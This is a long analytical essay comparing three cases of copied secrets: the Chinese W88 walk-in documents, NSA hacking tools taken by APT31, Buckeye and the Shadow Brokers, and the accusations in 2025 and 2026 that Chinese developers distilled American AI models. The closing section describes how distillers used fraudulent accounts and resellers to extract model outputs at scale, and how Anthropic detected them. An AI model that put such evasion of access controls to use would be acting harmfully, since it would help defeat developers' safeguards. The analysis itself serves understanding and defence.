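The Cox committee reported that the CIA believed Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in, but did not explain why the CIA believed this. One reason comes from an intelligence official, who told Pincus and Loeb that the man had failed a CIA lie-detector test. This is weak evidence, because such tests measure signs of stress, and someone who had just smuggled secrets out of China had good reason to be stressed even if he was telling the truth.

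Other officials doubted the CIA's conclusion. The FBI brought the man to the United States, interviewed him and decided he was genuine. In 1997 a team under Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviewed the translated pages. One participant said the team found it "baffling" that China would have planted such valuable information with a double agent. By October 2000 the CIA was calling the evidence about him "inconclusive", though it agreed that his information had proved accurate. Both agencies had a stake in the question, because the FBI had taken him in and the CIA had to explain why it had left most of his documents untranslated.

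The CIA had translated only the section titles and the 76 nuclear pages. According to one official, its linguists read the documents for information about Chinese weapons, but nobody checked them for American secrets. The full translation came four years later, partly because the papers seemed less urgent when the person who supplied them was a suspected plant. It showed that in the 1980s China had collected more secrets about American missiles than about warheads. The missile secrets had probably come from the Defense Department or its contractors, but the FBI had been investigating a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon then began hiring 450 counterintelligence specialists, as Pincus and Loeb (2000) reported in *Pentagon to Add 450 Experts to Protect Defense Secrets*.

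This mistake was avoidable. Whether or not the CIA trusted the man, American officials could check the American secrets in his papers against their own files. The CIA needed to trust him only to believe what he said about China.

The search for the leak also went badly. Energy Department investigators compared a list of people who had worked on the W88 with a list of people who had visited China or met Chinese scientists. The comparison led them to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The judge apologised to him. A later inquiry used 300 investigators from 11 agencies. After four years, they could not determine how China had obtained the information, which could have leaked from any of hundreds of American facilities.

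### Signal, blunder or double agent

*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critical assessment from Stanford University edited by the physicist Michael May, called the walk-in episode "somewhat bizarre". The Congressional Research Service lists most of the proposed explanations, which lead to different expectations about the documents and the man.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
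|---|---|
| China was signalling its nuclear strength, to deter American intervention in a regional crisis | Evidence of what China could build, in a form the Americans would notice |
| China wanted the CIA to trust a double agent | True information that cost China little, and a source who stayed where he could supply more |
| China wanted to set off a disruptive spy hunt | Clues pointing to American laboratories or scientists |
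| China sent him but released the nuclear pages by mistake | Mostly harmless papers with a few damaging ones among them |
| A rival of China planted the documents | Papers that embarrassed China but failed a careful check |
| The man acted for himself | A large, unsorted collection that harmed China, and a source who wanted money or a new life |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999) took seriously the idea that China meant the document as a signal, though it added that sending one might have been "a colossal misjudgment". The idea has some logic, since a smaller warhead would still be useful after the Americans learned about it. But the document showed what China knew about American warheads, not what it could build. Molotov's boast about the secret of the atomic bomb had likewise not shown that the Soviet Union could build one. China could have made its point better by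 displaying a missile, without admitting to espionage.

A signal would also have put China's spying at risk by alerting the United States. An outside panel that reviewed the intelligence agencies' findings wrote in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that China still had "major gaps" in its weapons programme, and the agencies thought China was almost certainly still spying to fill them. The 76 pages were also easy to overlook among 13,000, which is further evidence against a signal. China's later public denial is weaker evidence, because a government can tell a rival privately what it denies in public.

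The double-agent explanation accounts for the accuracy of the information, since a false source needs some true material to win trust. If the Los Alamos scientists were right, China may have lost little by giving away the W88 pages. It had more to lose by giving away the missile papers, because the Pentagon judged the American information in them highly classified and they apparently also set out China's own plans. The man also ended up living in the United States, where he could no longer collect new documents from a Chinese archive.

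The damaging spy hunt that followed does not show that China wanted one. Nothing in the documents led investigators to the leak, and the investigators settled on Lee by their own method. The affair also hurt China's contacts with the American laboratories. Johnston and colleagues write that China postponed or cancelled joint work on arms control after the first news of the Cox committee's conclusions.

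An accidental release is hard to rule out because a mistake can take almost any form, but it would have required Chinese intelligence to overlook the missile secrets as well as the nuclear ones. The size and accuracy of the collection also make a forgery by China's rivals unlikely, though a rival could have passed on genuine papers.

The public evidence best fits a man acting for himself. He brought a huge, mixed collection, apparently offered it to more than one government, and moved to the country that took it. If so, China's mistake was poor archive security, which apparently let one employee take the proof of the theft. The CIA may have had better reasons for its suspicion than a failed lie-detector test, but it has not published them.

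### China's answer

On 15 July 1999 the Chinese government published a long rebuttal of the Cox committee's report. It denied stealing anything and said the facts about the seven American warheads named in the report, such as their size, weight and shape, were available in open publications and on the internet. In a short paragraph, it also announced that China had mastered "the neutron bomb technology and nuclear weapon miniaturization technology".

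A neutron bomb is a nuclear weapon meant to do more of its damage by radiation and less by blast. The committee had accused China of stealing information about an American one from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the late 1970s. The Chinese government replied that a country with atomic and hydrogen bombs would naturally master the neutron bomb "through its own efforts over a reasonable period of time".

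So China confirmed that it had the capabilities in dispute and denied only their alleged origin. The admission did China little harm. Johnston and colleagues note that American specialists already knew about China's 1988 neutron bomb test. China had never deployed the weapon, and they thought it had little military use.

A display like this can make a denial of theft more believable, because the accusation often rests on a belief that the accused could not have done the work alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that observers start by seeing a 50% chance that China stole useful information. They think it had an 80% chance of developing small warheads by 1996 with that information and a 20% chance without it. When they learn that it succeeded, they should raise the probability of theft to 80%. If China's display then persuades them that its scientists had a 60% chance of succeeding on their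 own, the probability of theft falls to about 57%.

Showing skill cannot bring the probability of theft below the original 50%, as long as stolen information would have improved China's chances of success at all. Skilled scientists can also use stolen information, and probably get more out of it than unskilled ones. To bring the probability below 50%, the accused needs evidence about the alleged theft itself, such as proof that its own work came first.

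China said that its neutron bomb programme began in 1977. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, by the Harvard nuclear researcher Hui Zhang, is a technical history of China's nuclear weapons programme up to 1996, based partly on new Chinese-language sources. According to an encyclopedia article's summary of the book, the physicist Yu Min had chosen a technical approach to the neutron bomb by 1978, using what he could learn from news reports. These early dates are some evidence that China did the work itself, but the alleged theft took place at about the same time, so they do not clear China completely.

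"Mastered" may also have been an exaggeration. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that China tried to get more American neutron bomb data in 1995, which led some to suspect that the 1988 test had failed. The US government reportedly had no evidence that China had improved the weapon.

Beijing also could not use the display to rebut the walk-in's document, which was direct evidence that American information had reached China. Instead, it claimed that the information was public. The Los Alamos scientists' opinion gives this claim some support, but the US intelligence agencies had concluded that China obtained at least some classified information through espionage.

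### How much the stolen information helped

The Cox committee said that theft had saved China years of work and given it design information "on a par with our own". It argued that China had carried out too few nuclear tests (45) for it to have developed advanced warheads without help, since the United States had carried out more than 1,000. This comparison is at most suggestive, because countries test for many reasons and a latecomer can learn a great deal from published work and from knowing what others have achieved.

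The committee was originally investigating American satellite companies and had looked at this subject only briefly. John Spratt, a Democratic member, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee's staff heard about the W88 only in mid-October 1998. Members took testimony on it at two hearings and approved the report on 30 December. Spratt considered the record on this subject much thinner than the record on the companies.

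W. K. H. Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the nuclear weapons chapter of the Stanford assessment, found no published evidence that traced any Chinese weapon to American secrets. He thought it extremely improbable that a country would copy a warhead from partial information without drawings, and more plausible that China would use the ideas to improve its own designs. The Chinese system that most resembled the W88 was believed to be larger, and he did not consider it remotely a copy. He also pointed out that the committee was wrong to say the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, since it had deployed several types.

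Nicholas Rostow, a former lawyer for the committee, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. Outside critics could not check that evidence, but the intelligence agencies could, and they were more cautious than the committee. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), their team, which included weapon designers from the national laboratories, concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work by helping its scientists avoid less promising approaches. But China had also learned from publications, conferences, leaks and its own research, and the team could not tell how much each had contributed. The team thought China was more likely to have used American information to guide its own designs than to have copied American ones.

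A presidential advisory panel under Warren Rudman, a former senator, broadly agreed with the agencies' assessment. It rejected both the view that China had gained very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. The assessment is therefore the best guide from the time, although the agencies had only partial translations of the walk-in's papers.

Later evidence has mostly strengthened the case that China developed its smaller warheads largely through its own work. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, reported that they had begun research on smaller warheads in the 1970s and succeeded with a test in September 1992. The Chinese scientists had an obvious interest in saying so, but Zhang's history, which also draws on other evidence, finds that they had some of the important ideas before the alleged thefts. He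 concludes that public information does not show which ideas, if any, came from American secrets, but that Chinese experts must have done most of the calculations and engineering themselves.

In *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, Schneider (2026) uses the same history to argue that espionage did help. He points out that two warheads China had tested by 1996 performed much like American ones, and suggests they could be Chinese versions of the American designs. Two competent programmes with similar needs could also have reached similar results independently.

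Schneider is more convincing when he says Zhang's findings show how far many American analysts underestimated China's progress. Panofsky, for example, doubted that China would deploy a new generation of warheads, because in 1996 it had signed a treaty banning further tests. If Zhang is right, China had already tested the warheads it needed. The Stanford critics had good reason to say the Cox committee overstated the theft, but they were probably too quick to assume that China's warheads were less advanced as well.

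## American hacking tools in other hands, 2014 to 2017

A stolen hacking tool is harder to keep secret than a stolen warhead design. A weapons laboratory can learn from the design for years without showing anyone a warhead, but a hacking tool is of little use until its holder runs it on someone else's computer, where it may be noticed.

The tools came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computers. Many were *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to break into a computer or take control of it. Exploits are clandestine capabilities, because a software maker that learns of the flaw can issue a *patch*, an update that removes it. Like model weights, exploits are files that a thief can copy without the owner losing them.

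At least three groups obtained NSA tools. Two, both linked to China, used them secretly. The third, which called itself the Shadow Brokers, offered them for sale online. Security companies attribute the original tools to the "Equation Group", their name for the NSA's hackers. The companies use such nicknames to avoid offending governments.

### The tool called Jian

In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw after the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin caught someone exploiting it. Microsoft attributed the exploit to the Chinese hacking group APT31. For almost four years, the public had no reason to think anyone else had written it.

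Itkin and Cohen (2021), two researchers at the security company Check Point, then showed in *The Story of Jian* that APT31 had copied the exploit from the NSA. They named the exploit Jian, after a Chinese sword, and searched for other programs that shared an unusual feature of it. They found NSA files that the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. One of these, code-named EpMe, dated from 2013 or earlier and exploited the same flaw.

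Two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently, but these two programs also shared names and numbers that their developers could have chosen almost at random. One was a pair of characters that made no sense together to readers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Another was a name that the NSA had used in similar exploits since 2008.

Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA had a reason to write that code, because EpMe shared parts with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no apparent reason to include it, unless it was copying something it didn't fully understand. This is strong evidence that APT31 copied the NSA's exploit, rather than the other way around.

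The dates are less certain. Dates inside the files suggest that APT31 built the core of Jian in October 2014 and the finished tool in May 2015, though a programmer can alter such dates. Check Point's *Jian*, a shorter account, says the group used the tool from at least 2015, but the file dates don't show when anyone used it.

Itkin and Cohen think APT31 had the NSA's actual files, because it had copied from versions for two different types of Windows computer. It might have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or someone else's network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into a server the NSA used for its attacks.

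When Lockheed Martin caught Jian, APT31 lost the advantage of using an unknown flaw, but the exploit's origin stayed secret. Observers credited the group with an exploit it had copied, so they probably overestimated its ability to find new flaws. The NSA was better placed to recognise its own work, but if it did, it did not say so publicly.

### Buckeye's quiet attacks

Another Chinese group, Buckeye, had been using NSA tools, as the American security company Symantec revealed in May 2019. Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the first attack the company could identify to 31 March 2016. In that attack, the group targeted Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. An hour later, Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

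Someone used the same tools in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam in 2017, and kept using them until at least September 2018. By then Buckeye seemed to have disappeared, and American prosecutors had charged three alleged members. Symantec could not tell whether the group was still active or had passed the tools to someone else.

The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017, so Buckeye must have got it another way. Buckeye's version also differed from the published one and was apparently newer, since it could attack more recent versions of Windows. Symantec thinks Buckeye most likely recorded the network traffic from an NSA attack and built its own tools from what it captured. Symantec found less support for the possibility that Buckeye had broken into a badly secured NSA server or that an insider had leaked the tools. Buckeye never used the NSA's program for managing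 its tools, which suggests that Buckeye had only a few of them. That fits a recording of one attack better than a break-in to a server holding many tools.

If Symantec is right, others obtained the NSA's tools because the agency used them. Buchanan (2019), in *Why Are the U.S.'s Cyber Secrets Getting Stolen?*, treats this as a risk that comes with hacking capable rivals, and notes that the NSA also obtains foreign hackers' tools this way. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said in Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) that there is always a chance that a target will intercept a tool.

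Buckeye may have been trying to avoid the same mistake. Symantec found no sign that it had used the NSA tools on American targets, although it had often attacked American organisations before. Perlroth, Sanger and Shane (2019), in *Chinese spies used NSA hacking tools to attack PH, other US allies*, report that Symantec's researchers thought Buckeye might have assumed the Americans could defend themselves against their own weapons, or might not have wanted them to learn that it had the tools. Both reasons could have applied. APT31 was apparently less careful, since Lockheed Martin's discovery suggests that it used Jian against an American target.

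### What each use risks

A holder that wants to keep a copied tool secret has to weigh each target against the later ones it could lose if the owner recognises the tool. Suppose, as an invented example, that the owner has a 1 in 100 chance of recognising the tool each time the holder uses it. The chance that the owner still hasn't recognised it after 100 uses is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the holder attacks places that the owner watches closely, the chance of recognition might be 1 in 20 per use, and the chance that the tool is still secret would fall to about 36% after only 20 uses.

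If all the tool's future uses are worth 100 and recognition would end them, an attack with a 1 in 100 chance of recognition has an expected loss of 1, and an attack with a 1 in 20 chance has an expected loss of 5. A holder might therefore sensibly attack a Belgian university and leave a slightly more interesting American one alone if recognition is more likely there. A holder that expects the tool to stop working soon anyway should be less choosy, because it has fewer future uses to lose.

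An owner's chance of recognising its tool in other hands depends on where it can look. The NSA began watching for some of its own tools after one of its people left them exposed on a remote computer in about 2013. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), the person soon admitted the error, and the agency adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools. This might also have shown the agency what rival hackers were trying to attack. It saw no foreign spies or criminals using the tools on American or allied targets, so it did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers whose products were vulnerable. Not warning them also allowed the NSA to keep using the tools.

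In *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2016) doubted that the sensors could have detected much. He assumed that they watched traffic on the wider internet, but at least two of the tools attacked a firewall from inside the target's own network. The NSA would probably have had to break into the attacker's systems to see such an attack, and warning the manufacturers might then have revealed that break-in. If Weaver was right about the sensors, the lack of sightings was poor evidence that nobody had taken the tools, and in August 2016 the NSA learned that someone had.

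### The auction

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced that they had hacked the Equation Group and would auction its "cyber weapons". Good Morning America reported that they promised tools "better than Stuxnet", a program used against an Iranian nuclear site. They posted two encrypted archives, gave away the password to one as proof, and offered the password to the other to the highest bidder. They also said they would release more files to everyone if they received a total of one million bitcoins, then worth more than $500 million.

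The free files were genuine. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in 'ShadowBrokers' dump connects them to Equation malware* that more than 300 of them contained a version of an encryption method it had seen only in Equation Group programs. A few days later The Intercept (2016) published an NSA manual supplied by the former contractor Edward Snowden. Under the manual, the agency's hackers had to label one program with a particular string of characters, and the same string appeared in 14 of the files. A forger would have needed to know about the manual before it was published.

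The boast about Stuxnet had less support. *NSA and the No Good, Very Bad Monday* (Weaver, 2016) reports good workmanship in the free files but no special "NSA magic", and nothing newer than 2013. *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (Schneier, 2016) reports that the network equipment maker Cisco had patched several of the flaws years earlier, though one was new to the company. But the free files were only a sample, and the group had kept better tools back, as it said.

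The sale failed. The group tried crowdfunding, then offered the tools individually for a total of 1,000 bitcoins, as SecurityWeek reported. By January 2017 it had received about 10 bitcoins, or $7,800, and said it was giving up, according to VICE's *NSA Exploit Peddlers The Shadow Brokers Call It Quits*. Weaver had thought from the start that the auction was for show, since investigators can trace bitcoin payments and such a large and well-known sum would be hard to spend.

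The group's advertising also reduced the value of its tools. On 8 January 2017 it published a file list showing which Windows tools it had. On 14 March Microsoft patched the flaws used by four of them, including EternalBlue. Microsoft did not credit anyone with finding the flaws, as Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out. The NSA probably reported them, since it had seen the list and knew which flaws the tools used. Two former NSA employees told Perlroth and colleagues that the releases had forced the agency to give its stock of flaws to Microsoft and shut down some of its most sensitive counterterrorism operations.

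The group returned on 8 April and, apparently in protest at an American missile strike on Syria, released the rest of the archive it had tried to auction. *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper* (Clary, 2017) suggested that the affair might be over. Four days after that article, the group published the Windows tools. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed 12 exploits in this release. Microsoft had already patched the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows it still supported.

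But the patch protected only the computers on which someone had installed it. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft released it, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted hospitals across Britain. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Criminals could now use the NSA's tools against unpatched computers. Unlike an army whose missiles have been stolen, the NSA still had the tools too, but it could no longer count on them to work against computers that were kept up to date.

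### Why anyone would advertise

Under Green and Long's theory of military secrecy, the Shadow Brokers should have kept the tools secret instead of giving them away, because the NSA could counter them by reporting the flaws and the group had no obvious way to replace them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, raised much the same objection to the popular theory that Russia was responsible. He argued that Russia could have used the tools to attack other countries and to spot NSA hackers in its own networks, and that both uses depended on secrecy.

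The theory makes more sense if the group was mainly displaying its access to the NSA. When the first files appeared, Schneier guessed that they were a Russian warning to President Barack Obama not to punish Moscow for hacking the Democratic National Committee, as he later recalled in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2017). Snowden wrote that rivals had hacked the NSA's attack servers before, but that publicly demonstrating it was new. Releasing three-year-old firewall tools would have proved such access while giving up fairly little. The warning theory explains the release of the much more valuable Windows tools less well, especially as Obama had left office by then.

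Schneier also considered other culprits. He thought criminals would have used the tools themselves and a whistleblower would not have waited three years. A lone hacker might have been careless enough to publish them but seemed less likely to have broken into the NSA. Investigators presumed a Russian connection in 2016 but did not prove one, and Perlroth and colleagues still described the group as unidentified in 2019.

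The Shadow Brokers left the NSA unsure how much it had lost, because the agency could work out only what an intruder might have copied. In May 2017 the group threatened to publish data from foreign nuclear and missile programmes. Its release of genuine hacking tools did not prove that it had such data, but officials could hardly dismiss the threat when the group had carried out earlier ones.

The releases also affected the two quiet groups. Buckeye's attack tool relied on two Windows flaws, and Microsoft patched one of them in March 2017 because of the Shadow Brokers. Security companies could also now compare suspicious programs with the published originals, which is how Check Point traced Jian. Before the originals were published, an outsider who caught a copied tool could see what it did but had little chance of recognising whose it was.

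However, once the NSA tools were published in April 2017, anyone caught with one could claim to have downloaded it. Symantec could show that Buckeye had a separate source only because it found that the group had used NSA tools in attacks in 2016.

### Why a stolen model is harder to disable

An exploit can stop working when someone fixes the software flaw it depends on, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of its AI model. The thief of a model therefore has less to lose from recognition. In the earlier example, recognition destroyed future uses worth 100, so an attack with a 1 in 20 chance of recognition carried an expected loss of 5. If recognition destroyed only 20 of the 100, the expected loss would be 1.

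Buckeye had to send its tools into other people's networks, where Symantec eventually found them. A government could run a stolen model entirely on its own computers, so outsiders could examine neither the model file nor the model's answers. If the government let outsiders question the model, the developer would have to recognise the copy from its answers instead of by comparing two programs.

Ordinary use of an AI model also reveals less than ordinary use of a hacking tool. The NSA had to send working code to its targets, and Buckeye could apparently rebuild a tool from that code. An AI developer sends its customers only the model's answers, which are enough for distillation but don't contain the weights.

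Several thieves could also hold the same model without relying on each other to keep it secret. A patch weakens every copy of an exploit, so the Shadow Brokers' disclosures hurt Buckeye too. If one thief published a stolen model's weights, another thief's copy would work as well as before, though anyone with enough chips could then run the model too.

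## Chinese AI developers accused of copying American models, 2025 and 2026

American companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If the accusations are true, the developers hid how they got the answers but openly released the models trained on them. The accusations do not concern stolen weights, and nobody has publicly documented such a theft.

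### What distillation copies

In distillation, a developer adjusts the weights of one model, the *student*, until it tends to answer questions as another model, the *teacher*, did. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls this a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A copier can also have the teacher write out its reasoning, so that the student learns the steps as well as the answer, or have it grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used Claude for both.

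DeepSeek itself published good evidence of how much ability distillation can transfer. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its paper on R1 described training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The small model solved 73% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47%.

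Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the model itself. A distiller has to supply its own model, chips and engineers, and it copies mainly the skills it asks about. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2026 that foreign copiers could not reproduce the full abilities of American models but could sell something similar for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distiller also can't copy a model that the developer keeps in-house. And it has to keep sending requests to the victim's service, which leaves records, while a thief with the weights needs no further contact.

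### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation within days of R1's release, telling the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence but giving no details. It went further in a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee. *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, and its claim to have seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions.

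Anthropic published a more detailed accusation that month. It does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said three Chinese developers had gained access through resellers. By its account, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million questions and answers with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
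| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account data, and timing that matched its published product plans |

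Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these identifications. But it said other companies had seen some of the same people active on their services.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill.

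The next dispute was about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026 and which came close to the best American models. A week later Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian said that because Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

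Xian's reply is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some of them late in training, which can take much less time. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled its latest Fable model everywhere after the US government restricted it on 12 June, so some customers apparently had access before July.

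On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made the broadest accusation so far. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the six extracted billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They list the American models that several of the companies copied, but they don't give the evidence for each.

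The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but some of the dates don't fit. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 came out. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may mean later versions, but answers from models released after R1 can't explain why it was so good at launch.

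OpenAI added its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, but offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that K3 was distilled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

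The case that Chinese developers collected answers in breach of American companies' rules is fairly strong, because two competing companies and the US government describe similar methods. But all the accusers have something to gain from the accusation, and none has shown how much the answers contributed to any Chinese model.

### What the companies and Beijing said

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusation, and Chinese companies had still not responded by July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. DeepSeek had addressed the question earlier, in the revised R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that it had not deliberately put AI-written text into V3's initial training, although some of the web pages it had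 collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A developer could plausibly copy a rival this way without meaning to, which weakens one popular piece of evidence. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* mentions that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, but it could also have learned the name from the web. The odd names in the hacking tool Jian were much better evidence of copying, because the NSA's original was still secret when the Chinese group copied it.

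China's Ministry of Commerce replied more fully to the accusation over K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said that the United States had no evidence and was ignoring the short gap between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Translators at Georgetown University pointed out that the ministry was rejecting the accusation while arguing that everyone distils. The two positions are compatible, but the argument that everyone distils would matter less if the denial were a complete answer.

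Beijing responded to the September advisory in the same way. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Neither ministry addressed the fake accounts in these statements. The accounts are harder to defend as normal practice, because a developer does not need them to distil its own model or a model whose owner allows it.

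### Why the developers released their models

Keeping the models private would have done little to hide the copying, because the American companies found it in their own records of users' queries. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A distilled model also has its own weights, so publishing them does not give the victim a file that matches its own. The developers had most reason to hide how they got access, through resellers and fake accounts, because American companies could block that route once they understood it.

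Releasing the models, however, brought in money, because neither customers nor investors would pay much for a model they could not see. Gordon (2026) reports in Fortune that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax and Z.ai had already sold shares there in January. Moonshot's annualized revenue was over $200 million.

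It is less obvious why a company would give away the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and as Moonshot planned to do with K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. One reason is that foreign companies can run an open model on their own computers, without sending their data to China. Axios notes that open models could appeal to companies looking for an alternative to expensive American models. The developer can still charge customers who don't want to run such a large model themselves.

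Publishing can also help with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that sharing work openly earned a company respect and attracted talented people, and that keeping it closed gave only a temporary advantage. He said this before the dispute over R1, so he was not responding to it.

The legal risk was low, at least at first. Shen quotes experts who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. Anthropic accused the developers of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, a less serious charge than stealing a file. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

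The risk of sanctions has since grown. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions could follow within weeks. But by then the Chinese models had American users who did not want to lose them, and a hidden model would have had no such defenders. China's Ministry of Commerce cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent".

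### DeepSeek's costs and chips

R1 made American observers think much more highly of Chinese engineering. Many people called its release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security. Its low cost impressed them as well as its ability. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1, while American companies were spending billions on AI.

The figure was narrower than it sounded. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

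2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

With the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek said it used, this would take about 57 days. DeepSeek said the cost figure left out its earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of buying chips. The figure therefore covered one successful training run but not the cost of developing the ability to do one.

Outsiders could check roughly whether such a run was possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. This is about a third of the H800's rated maximum at the 16-bit precision that developers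 commonly use, a realistic rate for a competent team. Anyone can confirm the model's size by examining the published version, but the amount of training text is DeepSeek's own figure.

The American agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission hardly matters. Ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at $15 per million, the price Anthropic charged in 2025 for the output of its mid-range models. The objection is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without using an American model, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

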